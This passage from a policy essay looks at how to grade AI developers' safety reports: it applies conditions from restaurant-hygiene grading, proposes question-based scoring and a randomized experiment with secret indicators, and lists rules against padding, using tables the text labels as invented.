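| The information helps people choose | A diner can avoid a dirty kitchen | Yes for privacy or reliability, mostly no for catastrophic risk |
| It arrives when they choose | The grade is in the window | Partly: model reports come with the model, but grades may come months later |
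| They can understand it | A, B or C | Yes for letter grades, rarely for the test results behind them |
| The company notices their reaction | Sales fall | Sometimes: bad press is obvious, but a lost customer may not give a reason |
| The company can improve | It can clean the kitchen | Yes for its documents, less so for safety problems that nobody knows how to solve |

The first condition is the most serious problem. Avoiding a C-grade restaurant makes a diner safer, but switching to a safer chatbot doesn't protect a person from someone who uses the less safe one to build a weapon. Customers therefore have little selfish reason to act on the disclosures that matter most to safety graders.

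This makes regulators, insurers and large buyers more important readers than individual customers. Fung and colleagues point out that people who act on behalf of others also need information that fits their routines. A government purchasing department, for example, could require a particular test result before it signs a contract. It would need more detail than a letter grade provides, but less than a 240-page report.

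The fourth condition may matter less than it seems, because companies often act before anyone reacts. Manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution almost a year before the first figures came out. A developer might likewise improve its practices because it expects a bad grade, even if the grade would not have driven any customers away.

### Measuring information against length

The AI industry already publishes many test results, but much of the context is missing. Ghosh and colleagues tried to fill in their documentation template for 635 benchmarks and could complete a median of 10.7% of it. Some of the blanks may be due to gaps in their databases, but adding more scores would not fill them.

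None of the grading studies discussed so far compares a model report's score with its length. Someone could do this for one developer in a few days. They would take four successive model reports, choose a danger that all four cover, such as biological weapons, and count the pages in each report and in that section. They would then put the same ten questions to each section. STREAM's criteria suggest these:

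1. What score would show a dangerous capability?
2. How many questions or tasks did the test contain?
3. How did anyone check the answer key?
4. Which version of the model did the developer test?
5. Which safeguards were on?
6. What was the margin of error, and how many runs did it cover?
7. How did the score change under different test conditions?
8. How well did people of stated skill do?
9. What result would have changed the conclusion?
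10. How long did staff have to interpret the results before release?

A section would earn a point only for an answer a reader could use. Two people should score all four sections independently and in random order, with the dates removed. The figures below are invented to show how to read the results.

| Report | Total pages | Pages on biology | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 4 | 3 |
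| Second | 90 | 9 | 5 |
| Third | 160 | 18 | 6 |
| Fourth | 240 | 30 | 6 |

In this example, the second report has 50 more pages than the first and answers two more questions. The fourth has 80 more pages than the third but answers no more questions. That would be a reason to suspect padding, though the extra pages might describe new tests or other dangers. Scoring one test that appears in all four reports would show whether the developer had become more open about it. Counting the tests for which each report answers at least seven questions would give credit for new tests that are well reported.

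Tracking which questions stay unanswered is more useful than counting answers per page. If the same four questions go unanswered in every report while the reports get longer, the developer is probably avoiding them. Answers per page is a misleading measure because it would rank the first report well above the others, although that report answers only three questions.

### A fairer test of grading

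An experiment with announced and secret indicators, like the one proposed for the transparency index, would show whether companies publish more of what graders ask for. To find out whether readers learn anything, the graders would also have to test them.

Suppose graders want to start grading cyber evaluations. They sort 12 developers into pairs of similar size and openness, and toss a coin to decide which one in each pair to grade in the first year. The other six wait a year. The graders write 40 indicators, choose 20 at random to send to the first six developers, and keep the other 20 secret. They score all 12 developers on all 40 indicators before the start and again after a year.

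They also recruit cybersecurity specialists who haven't seen the indicators. Each specialist gets one developer's documents, from either before or after the first grading, and has two hours to answer questions such as "Could this model break into an up-to-date company network without help?" They may answer "can't tell". An auditor supplies the correct answers, and wrong answers lose points, so that confident but misleading documents don't score well.

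These results are also invented:

| Measure | Graded in first year | Waiting | Effect of grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced indicators met | 40% to 58% | 40% to 46% | 12 points |
| Secret indicators met | 40% to 47% | 40% to 45% | 2 points |
| Specialists' score | 30% to 36% | 31% to 34% | 3 points |

The effect of grading is the gain among graded developers minus the gain among those that waited. For the announced indicators, this is 18 − 6 = 12 points. Here grading strongly affected what companies wrote about the announced subjects, but had little effect on what they wrote about other subjects or on what specialists could work out. If the specialists' score had also risen by 12 points, it would hardly matter that companies had written to satisfy the rubric, because its questions would have been the right ones.

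The Los Angeles dispute suggests two precautions. Graders should also score documents from a few earlier years, in case the two groups were already changing at different rates. The same people should score old and new documents together, with the dates removed, so that a change in their standards isn't mistaken for progress.

They should also avoid measuring success by the number of accidents. Ho and colleagues studied the Los Angeles data because they hoped to use hospital admissions in a trial of restaurant grading in Seattle and its county. They found that chance variation would make even a 20% fall in admissions hard to detect. California's 1999 admissions for food-borne illness averaged 1.3 a month in each of the 57 areas in the original study. Serious AI incidents are probably too rare for 12 companies to provide a useful comparison.

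Twelve companies is a small sample, even for measuring disclosure. By luck alone, the graded developer would gain more in all six pairs one time in 64, and in at least five pairs about one time in nine. A single unusual company could therefore leave the question open. Repeating the experiment with other risk areas would help.

Developers that are waiting may also copy those being graded, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. The graders could reduce this by publishing the announced indicators and the grades only after the year is over, but the public would have to wait for them. Companies could still tell each other what graders had asked.

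### Rules that resist padding

Graders can make padding less profitable, although developers could get round every rule to some extent.

| Rule | What it discourages | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Credit only for usable figures | Vague descriptions | Some important facts aren't numbers |
| Penalties for missing negative results | Reporting only good news | Developers may run fewer tests |
| A length limit on the graded summary | Burying results | Developers choose what to put in it |
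| A cap on marks until hard questions are answered | Collecting easy points | Graders decide which questions are hard |
| Secret indicators | Writing to the rubric | Companies can't know what readers want |

Under the first rule, graders would give no point for "extensive testing" but would give one for a score reported with the number of questions, runs and active safeguards. But a precise number can be trivial, and readers may learn more from an explanation of why managers overruled the safety team. Graders could accept such an explanation if it says what was decided, when and by whom.

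To penalise missing results, graders need to know which results are missing. A developer could give an independent body a list of its planned tests before running them. Graders could then award one point for each listed test the developer reports, whatever the result, and deduct two for each one it leaves out. McCaslin and colleagues note that medicine and the social sciences have similar practices. Developers might still try tests informally first and list only those that went well, or list very few. Requiring every developer to run the same core tests would limit this, at least until developers learned to train their models for those tests.

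A length limit should apply only to the part that earns points, because specialists still need the details. McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page reporting template with STREAM, which suggests that a summary can be short and still cover the essentials. Graders could allow a five-page summary for each danger, including a table of every test, and use the appendices only to check the summary. A developer might then move its worst results to the appendices, where fewer people would find them. To prevent this, the rules should require the summary to include any result that crossed a threshold or was worse than the previous model's.

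A cap would reverse the order of the two developers in the first example. If nobody could score above 50% without answering at least three of the five hard questions, the developer with only easy answers would drop from 75% to 50%. The other would keep its 60% and move ahead. But a developer that can't answer the hard questions for security reasons might stop trying, so statements from outside bodies should count as answers.

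Graders also shouldn't decide by instinct which questions matter most. Ghosh and colleagues interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists about which missing facts blocked their work and which would only have added to it. Similar interviews with people who use safety disclosures would give a cap a better basis.

Secret indicators are the hardest of these rules to game and the least fair. A company could reasonably complain that it lost marks for not answering a question nobody had asked. Publishing the scores reveals the indicators, so graders have to write new ones every year and keep a fixed core for comparisons over time. They could report the secret indicators separately and leave them out of the grade. A large gap between the two scores would then be a sign that the company may be writing for the graders.
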